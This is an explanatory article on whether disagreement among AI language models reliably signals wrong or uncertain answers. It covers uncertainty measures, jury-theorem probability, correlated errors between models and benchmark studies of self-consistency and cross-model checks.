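# Whether disagreement among AI systems reliably signals uncertainty in their outputs

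## What it means for AI systems to disagree, and what disagreement might tell us

AI systems disagree when they give incompatible answers to the same question, or when one rejects what another wrote. The systems concerned are mostly large language models, the text-producing programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so users look for signs beyond the writing itself of which answers to trust. Many now give the same question or draft to several systems and treat disagreement as a warning and agreement as reassurance. Researchers study this practice as part of uncertainty quantification, which tries to estimate how likely an output is to be wrong.

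Suppose a reader asks three AI systems whether vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in healthy older adults. Two answer no and one answers yes. The reader will probably lean towards no and feel some need to check. But the same two-to-one split could have different causes. The lone system may be wrong, or the other two may have picked up the same mistake from the same web pages. One system may have taken the question to include people who also take calcium. Medical researchers may be divided. Or the system that answered yes may have done so by chance, and would answer no if asked again.

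### Forms of disagreement and how to measure them

Short answers are the easiest to compare. A program extracts the final number, option letter or yes/no from each reply and checks whether they match. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) first convert numbers to one format, so that 26 and 26.00 count as the same answer. They then measure the spread of answers by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of replies that give a particular answer. Entropy is zero when all replies match. With five replies and natural logarithms, a four-to-one split gives 0.50 and five different answers give 1.61. Arana and colleagues apply this to repeated replies from one model, but the calculation is the same for a panel, a set of systems that answer the same item separately. The vitamin D split has an entropy of 0.64, regardless of which side is right.

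Longer texts need a different method of comparison, because two reports can say the same thing in different words. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris," "It's Paris," and "The capital of France is Paris", three strings with the same meaning. One method is to group replies that share a meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. Another is to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate how close the lists are. Closeness is an imprecise measure for a full report. Two reports on vitamin D might describe the same trials in similar terms and differ only in their conclusions, and a similarity score could easily rate them as nearly identical. A reader who cares about the conclusion has to compare the reports claim by claim.

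AI judges disagree when they give the same work different scores. The gap between scores alone is a poor measure of disagreement, since one judge may mark everything two points lower than another and still rank the work in the same order. Raw agreement can also mislead, because judges sometimes agree by chance. If two judges each pass 90% of drafts at random, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two judges who each pass 90% of drafts agree on 85% of them, their kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which means they agree only slightly more than chance would predict.

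A critic's objection to a draft is a different kind of disagreement, because the critic has read the answer before responding. The simplest measures are whether the critic rejects the draft and how many objections it lists. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a measure that needs no written criticism. It gives one model's answer to a second model and records the probability the second model assigns to each token (a small piece of text). In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, says the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 (it was 1941), and Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, assigns that year a low probability. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so a one-token answer with a probability of 0.02 scores 50. Gorbett and Jana also asked the second model directly whether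 the answer was correct, and found its verdicts far less informative than the probabilities. A critic's probabilities may therefore indicate a mistake even when it raises no objection.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who compare AI systems may believe that disagreement predicts error, that agreement rules out error, or that disagreement reveals an open question, meaning one that the available evidence does not settle. People often hold these beliefs together, but any of them can be true while the others are false. The table gives invented counts for three sets of questions, with one system as the reader's main source and a second as a check. Each set contains 100 questions with known answers, and Set C also contains 20 that nobody can yet answer. The two systems disagree on all 20 of those, which the table omits because they fit neither column.

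| | Main system right | Main system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Systems agree | Set A: 60; Set B: 40; Set C: 80 | Set A: 15; Set B: 0; Set C: 20 |
| Systems disagree | Set A: 5; Set B: 57; Set C: 0 | Set A: 20; Set B: 3; Set C: 0 |

In set A, disagreement predicts error. The main system is wrong on 20 of the 25 questions where the systems disagree and on 15 of the 75 where they agree. Agreement does not rule out error, since those 15 errors make up 43% of the main system's mistakes. The set contains no open questions, so none of the disagreements indicates one.

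Set B is the reverse. Agreed answers are never wrong, but disputed answers are still right 19 times in 20. A reader who threw out every disputed answer would lose 57 correct ones to avoid three wrong ones. Disagreement always has some predictive value when agreed answers are never wrong, because any errors must be among the disputed ones. In set C, every dispute is over an open question, while both systems agree on all 20 wrong answers to settled questions.

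Disagreement is harder to interpret when the question itself is in dispute. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten kinds of task. It traced disagreement to two sources, hard questions that the models could not answer and questions with many acceptable answers. On XSum, a test of summarising news articles, disagreement was a poor guide to which summaries were bad, because good summaries can differ a great deal. Disagreement worked best on tests where the models' correct answers overlapped most, with a correlation of 0.72 across tests between that overlap and the measure's success. A question with many acceptable answers, such as how to summarise a news article, is not quite the same as an unsettled question in medicine that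 has no established answer yet.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the standard division of uncertainty by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili might give even odds in both cases. No further information will settle the toss, and statisticians call this kind of uncertainty, which lies in the question or the data, aleatoric. A dictionary will settle the Swahili question (the word means head), so that uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. Lin and colleagues point out that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or for handing the matter to someone else. The reader with the vitamin D question would specify the dose and the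 population in the first case, and look for the trials in the second.

With several models, information theory can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. It equals the average entropy of the individual models, which is the aleatoric part, plus a remainder that grows with the differences between them, which is the epistemic part. If two models each give "yes" a probability of 50%, the average is 50% and the entropy is one bit, all of it aleatoric because each model is that uncertain by itself. If one model instead gives "yes" 100% and the other gives it 0%, the average and the total entropy are unchanged, but the whole bit is epistemic because neither model is uncertain by itself. With only one model, the remainder is zero by construction. Lin and colleagues note that this counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric,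 even when the model simply lacks a fact.

Whether disagreement between models indicates missing knowledge depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined, and researchers define it differently. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a case where two models flatly contradict each other. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement call it maximal in this case. Those who define it by how many models remain compatible with the data call it close to minimal, since only two candidates are left. Conversation further blurs the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, because the uncertainty from an ambiguous question looks irreducible until the system can ask what the user meant.

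### From committees of classifiers to repeated samples

Researchers were using several models to expose gaps in knowledge long before chatbots existed. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that a group of similar networks could reduce classification errors that remained after other improvements. Two years later Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, used disagreement to choose training data. They trained a committee of simple classifiers on the same examples, then asked a teacher questions on which the committee was evenly split between yes and no. In a guess-the-number game, such a question ideally halves the range of remaining numbers, while random questions yield less and less as the range shrinks. The teacher was always right and the classifiers could in principle match it perfectly, so they could disagree only because data was missing. Lakshminarayanan,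 Pritzel and Blundell (2016, published 2017), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, applied the approach to modern networks. They trained several networks, five by default, from different random starting points, averaged the predictions, and found higher uncertainty on examples unlike the training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, then obtained something like a committee from a single model.

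A language model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Wang and colleagues had a model reason through each question 40 times and took the most common final answer. With PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples giving the most common answer correlated with accuracy, and proposed treating a low share as a sign of uncertainty. When self-consistency is used as a measure of uncertainty, it refers to this share. The measure works directly only when answers come from a fixed set, because free-text answers first need a rule for deciding when two of them agree.

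Repeated sampling cannot expose a wrong answer that a model gives again and again. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Kimia Hamidieh says that getting the same reply from ChatGPT many times does not make it correct, and that a different reply from Claude or Gemini adds information that more samples from ChatGPT would not. Hamidieh and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as 1 minus the average similarity among one model's own answers, and total uncertainty as 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. Epistemic uncertainty is total minus aleatoric uncertainty. If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.40 to other models' answers, its aleatoric uncertainty is 0.05, its total uncertainty is 0.60 and its epistemic uncertainty is 0.55. Among the 5% of answers that varied least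 between samples, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic scores than right ones. The researchers warn that the epistemic score will be too low when the comparison models share training data or design biases.

Researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" less consistently than the formulas suggest. Hamidieh and colleagues treat variation among one model's samples as aleatoric, while Arana and colleagues treat it as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Checking whether the experimenters varied the sample or the model is safer than relying on the label.

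### Scoring a warning

Researchers who score disagreement numerically can test whether wrong answers get higher scores than right ones. They usually measure this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every right one.

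Suppose a main system and four others answer the same ten questions. Each question's warning score is how many of the other four systems contradict the main one.

| Systems that contradict the main answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Coverage if the reader accepts scores up to this one | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 25% (1 of 4) |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 17% (1 of 6) |
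| 2 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 25% (2 of 8) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 33% (3 of 9) |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 40% (4 of 10) |

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The wrong answers with scores of 3 and 4 outrank all six right answers, for 12 points. The wrong answer with a score of 2 outranks five right answers and ties with one, for 5.5 points. The wrong answer that no system contradicted ties with three right answers and ranks below the other three, for 1.5 points. The total is 19 out of 24, or 0.79.

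Published values are often lower. Using open models of at most 8 billion parameters, Gorbett and Jana report an average of 0.73 for their perplexity score and 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The figure also becomes imprecise when a model makes few mistakes, because each mistake then has a large effect on it. Arana and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 130 prompts and obtained 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.77, so the signal could be nearly useless or fairly good.

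AUROC does not determine the cutoff between accepting an answer and checking it. Choosing that cutoff means trading coverage, the share of items the system handles itself, against the error rate on those items. In the worked example, a reader who accepts everything has 40% errors. Setting aside the two answers with scores of 3 and 4 lowers the error rate to 25% at 80% coverage. Gains on real tests can be smaller. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Hamidieh and colleagues measured 66.2% accuracy on the retained 80% of questions when they used repeated sampling to choose which to drop, and 69.2% when they added disagreement between models.

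A stricter threshold can also make the accepted answers less accurate. When the reader in the worked example goes from accepting answers with scores up to 1 to accepting only unanimous answers, the error rate rises from 17% to 25%, because two right answers drop out and the unanimous mistake stays in. Only a threshold that withholds all ten answers removes that mistake.

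## What probability theory allows us to infer from agreement and disagreement

If two systems give different answers to a question with one right answer, we can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing the right answer. Their agreement, however, does not show whether they are right. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes two experts taking the same test. If they disagree on any question, they cannot both have scored 100%, but if they agree on every question, their shared score could be anything from 0% to 100%.

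The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate. Suppose two systems disagree on a share d of the questions. At least one system is wrong on each of those questions, so the two error rates add up to at least d, and their average is at least d/2. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, quote measured disagreement rates of 16% to 38% between leading models of similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, so the average error rates must have been at least 8% to 19%. A user who will tolerate 5% errors from each system knows that at least one has exceeded the limit once they disagree on more than 10% of questions. The user learns very little from a lower rate of disagreement, since both systems could be making the same mistakes.

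These inferences assume that each question has one right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel mentions MT-Bench, a dataset in which people judge which of two chatbot replies is better and agree with each other about 80% of the time. If every comparison has a right verdict, those judges are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. But if some comparisons are a matter of taste, judges can disagree without anyone being wrong.

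When two systems disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is wrong. On such questions, their average error rate is therefore d/2 plus the rate at which both are wrong, a relationship that *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) proves for groups of classifiers. The d/2 bound leaves out the both-wrong rate, which, unlike the disagreement rate, cannot be counted without an answer key.

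### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for asking several advisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies when a group chooses between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. Suppose each member has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. Then the majority's probability of being right increases as the group grows, and approaches 1. If p is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

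If three systems err independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This is the sum of the chance that all three are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) and the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%). With nine such systems, the majority is right 98.0% of the time.

If two systems' errors are independent, learning that one system got a question wrong does not change the probability that the other did. Running the systems separately does not guarantee independence, because they may have learned the same mistakes.

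Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the independence condition and the competence condition (p above one half) are in fundamental tension. For example, suppose every system answers the same 80% of questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 20%, which are trick questions. Each system is competent across the whole set, but their errors coincide completely, so the majority is right 80% of the time no matter how many systems vote. Considering the trick questions separately doesn't make the theorem apply, because no system is competent on them.

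Uneven difficulty can make a majority vote less accurate even when each system is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of 14 independent systems with 70% accuracy on every question is correct 93.8% of the time. If accuracy is instead 51% on half the questions and 89% on the other half, the average is still 70%, but the vote is correct only 76.5% of the time. Average benchmark accuracy is therefore not enough to predict a vote's accuracy.

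### How often two systems are wrong together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the both-wrong rate. Let p1 and p2 be the two error rates, and record each system's result on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Both are wrong when the product of the two results is 1, so the both-wrong rate is the average of that product. The covariance of the results is this average minus p1·p2. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for results of this kind are √(p1(1−p1)) and √(p2(1−p2)). Rearranging gives:

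both-wrong rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance. The second is the extra overlap from correlation.

The error rates alone also limit how often both systems can be wrong. The both-wrong rate is at most the smaller of p1 and p2, because the better system must be wrong whenever both are. It is at least p1 + p2 − 1, or zero if that is negative. These limits, known as Fréchet bounds, are wide. Gorbett and colleagues point out that with error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of questions, but the maximum is 5%, ten times as much.

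Suppose two systems each err on 20% of two-option questions, with a correlation of ρ = 0.4 between their errors. Both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 10.4%, of questions. Each system is wrong while the other is right on another 9.6%, so disagreement occurs on 48% of the questions that a given system gets wrong.

| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | Systems disagree | Share of one system's errors exposed | Error rate among agreed answers |
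|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (lowest possible) | 0% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 80% | 5.9% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 19.2% | 48% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

As the correlation rises, disagreements become rarer and agreed answers become less reliable. A user who sees only the agreement rate could easily mistake its rise for an improvement. When the two systems disagree, each is right exactly half the time, whatever the correlation, because their error rates are equal.

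A checker whose errors are uncorrelated with the main system's can still be less useful than a more accurate checker whose errors are correlated. Suppose the main system errs on 10% of two-option questions. If a checker also errs on 10%, with an error correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7% of questions, and disagreement exposes 63% of the main system's errors. If a weaker checker errs on 40%, with no correlation, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and disagreement exposes 60% of the main system's errors. The weaker checker also disagrees with the main system on 42% of questions, compared with 12.6% for the better checker, and the main system is right in most of those 42%.

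With more than two options, both systems can be wrong and still disagree. Suppose the systems with 20% error rates and ρ = 0.4 answer questions with four options, and that when both are wrong, each picks one of the three wrong options at random. Both then give the same wrong answer on about 3.5% of questions and different wrong answers on about 6.9%. Disagreement now exposes 83% of each system's errors, up from 48% with two options. In roughly a quarter of disagreements, though, neither answer is right, so choosing between the two would not help. The improvement also disappears if one wrong option is so plausible that both systems always pick it when they are wrong.

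### The effective number of votes

For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics. It compares how much the share of wrong votes varies from question to question in a real panel with how much it would vary among independent voters. If k voters have the same error rate and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of that share is (1 + (k−1)ρ)/k times the variance of a single vote. For n independent voters it is 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

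k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Nine systems with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 count as 9/1.8, or 5, independent votes. At 0.4 they count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, close to the 2.2 that Kohli found for a real panel of nine AI judges. Adding nine more systems with the same correlation raises the figure only to 2.3. It can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2.5 here, because the systems' shared variation does not average out.

The formula is a useful summary, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues construct a three-member panel in which all three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. Each member is 70% accurate and the pairwise correlation is about 0.52, so by the formula the panel is equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent votes. Yet its majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% expected from three independent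 members with the same accuracy. But all three members are wrong on 20% of questions, compared with 2.7% if they were independent, and a unanimous answer is wrong 29% of the time instead of 7%.

### Why pairwise correlations do not fix the all-wrong rate

The all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every system in a panel gets wrong, limits what the panel can achieve. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that any method that ends by choosing one of the panel's answers must fail on those questions. Researchers often report the correlations between pairs of systems, but Chen shows with a small example that these are not enough to calculate the all-wrong rate for three or more systems. The table shows the example's two panels, each answering four questions.

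| Question | Panel X: systems that are wrong | Panel Y: systems that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both panels, every system is wrong on two questions out of four, and every pair is wrong together on one. That is the rate expected if errors were independent (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in panel X and 25% in panel Y, whereas three fully independent systems would have a rate of 12.5%. Any formula that uses only error rates and pairwise correlations therefore gives the same result for both panels.

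The problem remains with more accurate systems. Three systems that each err on 20% of questions, with pairwise error correlations of 0.4, can all be wrong together on anywhere from 0.8% to 10.4% of questions. If each question has two options, a user would see unanimous answers on 71.2% of questions and a two-to-one split on the rest at both extremes. When the all-wrong rate is 10.4%, the lone dissenter is always wrong, and so are 14.6% of unanimous answers. When it is 0.8%, only 1.1% of unanimous answers are wrong, but the dissenter is always right, so the majority errs on 29.6% of all questions, compared with 20% for each system alone.

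Chen also describes a simple way for large panels to go wrong, in which every system gets certain questions wrong and the systems err independently on the rest. If 5% of questions are of the first kind and each system's overall error rate is 20%, the pairwise correlation is only about 0.21. The all-wrong rate, meaning the share of questions that every system on the panel gets wrong, is 5.4% with three systems and still 5.0% with nine, whereas nine independent systems would all be wrong about once in two million questions. A common statistical model, the single-factor Gaussian copula, predicts an all-wrong rate that keeps falling towards zero as systems are added, even when fitted to the correct pairwise figures. In a test on 67 real models, it predicted less than half the all-wrong rate that Chen observed.

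### Disagreement among good systems

Disagreement is common even when all of Condorcet's conditions hold. On a two-option question, K independent systems with accuracy p are all right with probability p^K and all wrong with probability (1−p)^K. Otherwise, at least one system disagrees with the others. The table gives the probability of disagreement and the probability that the majority is right.

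| Accuracy of each system | Three systems: majority right | Three systems: some disagreement | Nine systems: majority right | Nine systems: some disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 99.0% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 63.0% | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 48.0% | 98.0% | 86.6% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 27.0% | 99.9% | 61.3% |

Going from three systems to nine makes the majority more reliable in every row, and also makes disagreement more common. Sasahara and colleagues show that both probabilities approach 1 as a panel grows, as long as accuracy is above 50% and below 100%. They focus on what they call visible dissent, a split with at least two votes on each side. With 20 systems of 90% accuracy, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but visible dissent occurs on about 61% of questions.

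As a panel grows, the \probability of visible dissent and the probability of a correct majority both approach 1, and which does so faster depends on whether accuracy is above or below 80%. With K systems of accuracy p, the chance of no dissent in a large panel shrinks roughly in proportion to p^K, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly in proportion to (2√(p(1−p)))^K. These rates are equal when p = 2√(p(1−p)), which gives p = 0.8. At 80% accuracy or more, a correct majority is more likely than visible dissent at every panel size. Below 80%, dissent eventually becomes more likely, first at 6 systems for 60% accuracy, 14 for 70% and 32 for 75%.

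The 80% figure compares the probabilities of two events that often occur together, since a divided panel can have a correct majority, so it does not mark the point at which disagreement starts or stops being a useful warning. How much a split should worry a user depends on its margin, the number of votes by which the majority leads. Under independence, Sasahara and colleagues give the probability that the majority is right as 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^m), where p is each system's accuracy and m is the margin. With three systems of 80% accuracy, a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. A two-to-one answer has a margin of one and is right 80% of the time, the same as a single system. An eight-to-six majority has a margin of two, so it is as likely to be right as two systems that agree. Disagreement among good systems is therefore normal, but it is still a reason to be less confident in the answer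 they split on.

Too much agreement can be suspicious. Nine independent systems, each 80% accurate, would be unanimous on only about 13% of questions. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimous evidence can reduce confidence when there is a small chance of a systemic failure. Suppose that on 1% of two-option questions, a shared fault makes every system give the same answer, which is right half the time. Otherwise the systems are independent and 80% accurate. Three unanimous systems are then right 97.5% of the time, and five are right 98.4% of the time. Twenty are right only 77% of the time, because 20 independent systems would all be right on only about 1% of questions, which makes the shared fault a plausible explanation for their agreement.

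Sasahara and colleagues found a similar effect from correlated errors when they simulated 14 systems with 70% accuracy. Independent systems would visibly disagree on about 95% of questions and would all be wrong on about one in 20 million. With a moderate correlation (0.5) in the underlying scores that generated the votes, disagreement fell to 63% of questions, and the systems were all wrong on about one in 66. A panel that disagrees less than independent systems would may share errors, or it may be answering easy questions. Correlation does not always reduce disagreement either, since Sasahara and colleagues give an example of a positively correlated panel that splits more often than an independent one. A low rate of disagreement is a reason to investigate, but it does not measure the correlation.

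### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Contradictions can prove that two systems share some errors, even if we don't know any right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. Each system judges each claim separately. A system that accepts both has contradicted itself and must have accepted a false claim. If two systems each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

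A system can accept the false claim in a pair either by accepting both claims or by accepting the false one and rejecting the true one. When two systems accept the same false claim, there are therefore four possible combinations, and an observer without an answer key can recognise only the one in which both systems accept both claims. The share of pairs on which this happens, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is thus a lower bound on how often the two systems accept the same false claim. The bound holds whether or not their errors are independent.

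In one example, two systems judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false one, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. The rate of shared error is therefore 10%, but the verdicts alone show only that it is at least 6%, because both systems accept both claims in 6 of those pairs. In the other 4, they accept only the false claim, which looks the same as agreement on a true claim. If the systems accept only the true claim in the remaining 90 pairs, the same verdicts are compatible with any rate from 6% to 100%. Swapping which claim is true in a pair turns correct agreement into shared error without changing the verdicts, so further analysis of the verdicts cannot determine the rate without assumptions about which claims are true.

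The method is weakest for systems that have learned to be consistent, which are the ones people would most like to use. Such a system seldom accepts both a claim and its opposite, so its errors are nearly all flips and the floor falls towards zero, however many errors it shares with others. If two systems share a false belief about vitamin D and fractures, each will accept the false claim and reject its opposite, and the check will not detect the error. The claims in each pair must also contradict each other, because accepting both shows an error only if they cannot both be true.

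### The size of the correlation

None of these formulas gives the actual correlation between two AI systems' errors. For two-option questions, a user who knows the systems' error rates can calculate it from how often the systems disagree. If two systems each err on 20% of questions and disagree on 19.2%, both are wrong on 20% − 9.6%, or 10.4%, which means a correlation of 0.4. But if each system's error rate on this user's questions is 25%, the same disagreement rate means that both are wrong on 15.4%. To find out which error rate applies, the user needs to test the systems on similar questions with known answers.

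The share of errors that disagreement reveals can also vary widely from pair to pair. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the pairwise correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.60. Two systems that each get 20% of two-option questions wrong would disagree on 67% of one system's errors at a correlation of 0.16, and on 32% at 0.60.

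## Benchmark tests of disagreement as a predictor of wrong answers

Researchers test whether disagreement predicts errors by using questions with known answers. They put each question to a model, check its answer against the answer key, and compute a warning score for the answer without using the key. The AUROC measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones.

Multiple-choice answers are simple to mark, but researchers usually have another language model mark free-text answers, so some of the recorded errors may be the marker's. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 as the marker. It cites an earlier check in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters 93% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (92%).

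A score that requires several models is worth using only if it predicts wrong answers better than a score from one model. The usual baseline is therefore self-consistency, the share of one model's repeated answers that match.

### How well one model's consistency predicts its errors

Self-consistency works well on some tasks. Arana and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.96 for instructions with a checkable format, such as listing three colours as a JSON array, but only 0.68 for school arithmetic and 0.66 for multiple-choice questions. The type of task mattered more than the model. The AUROCs for the four models were 0.64 (GPT-4o), 0.75 (Claude Haiku 4.5), 0.79 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.80 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

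A much larger test gave worse results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Self-consistency correlated positively with correctness for every combination of model, prompt and test, but only weakly to moderately (0.20 to 0.59). The table shows the GPQA results, taking the most common of the 50 answers as the model's answer.

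| Model | Wrong overall | Share of answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, was the most consistent but no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. Accepting only its highly consistent answers, which made up 77% of the total, would have lowered the error rate from 52% to 48%. Those answers contained about 71% of its errors (0.77 × 0.48 / 0.52).

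On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they wrote their own prompts. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data to see where the agreement came from. They estimated how strongly GPT-4.1 favoured each wrong option on a question, then simulated independent answers with those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in the model's wrong GPQA answers. Taking more samples would therefore mostly improve the estimate of which option the model prefers, and that option may be wrong.

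Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same content on 56% of questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Both models chose option D less often than chance, whatever it contained. Ding cautions that a few GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key, which would make the models look less accurate than they are. The participants did not record the exact model versions, but a smaller rerun with known versions again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini and no more accurate.

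In an exploratory check on another provider's models, Ding asked three Claude models 48 GPQA questions, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least eight times out of ten on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, 20% of the answers that were this consistent were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison used only 12 to 15 questions, and the difference from chance was not statistically significant for Opus.

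In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called a model's wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as that answer. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of their errors.

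Tan and colleagues tested error detectors on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, which groups a model's samples by meaning and measures their spread, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Scores below 0.5 are possible because every wrong answer in the self-consistent group was fully consistent, while some of the right answers were not. Methods based on repeated sampling therefore do badly on these errors by definition. But asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked less well on them than on errors that varied, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75.

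A second model may help because it often makes different confident errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Ding's 50% to 71% is compatible with this because it counts only questions that both models got wrong, and with four options two wrong answers will often match by chance. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect errors from the answering model's internal activations, then added a second classifier that used another model's activations as that model read the answer. Adding the second classifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when they trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

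### Comparing one model's answers with those of others

Most users of commercial chatbots cannot see internal activations but can compare the text of the answers, and Hamidieh and colleagues developed their measure for this situation. Their total score is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic scores. The model's similarity to itself cancels out in this sum, so the total measures only how far the model's answers differ from those of other models. The model in the earlier example, with a self-similarity of 0.95, had a total score of 0.60 and an epistemic score of 0.55. A much less consistent model, with a self-similarity of 0.50, would have the same total if its answers were equally far from those of the other models, but its epistemic score would be only 0.10.

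Hamidieh and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Granite-3.0-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in turn. The ten tasks covered question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarisation, and Llama-3-70B marked the answers. They computed the total score from two answers per model and the single-model baseline from ten answers by one model, so that both used ten samples.

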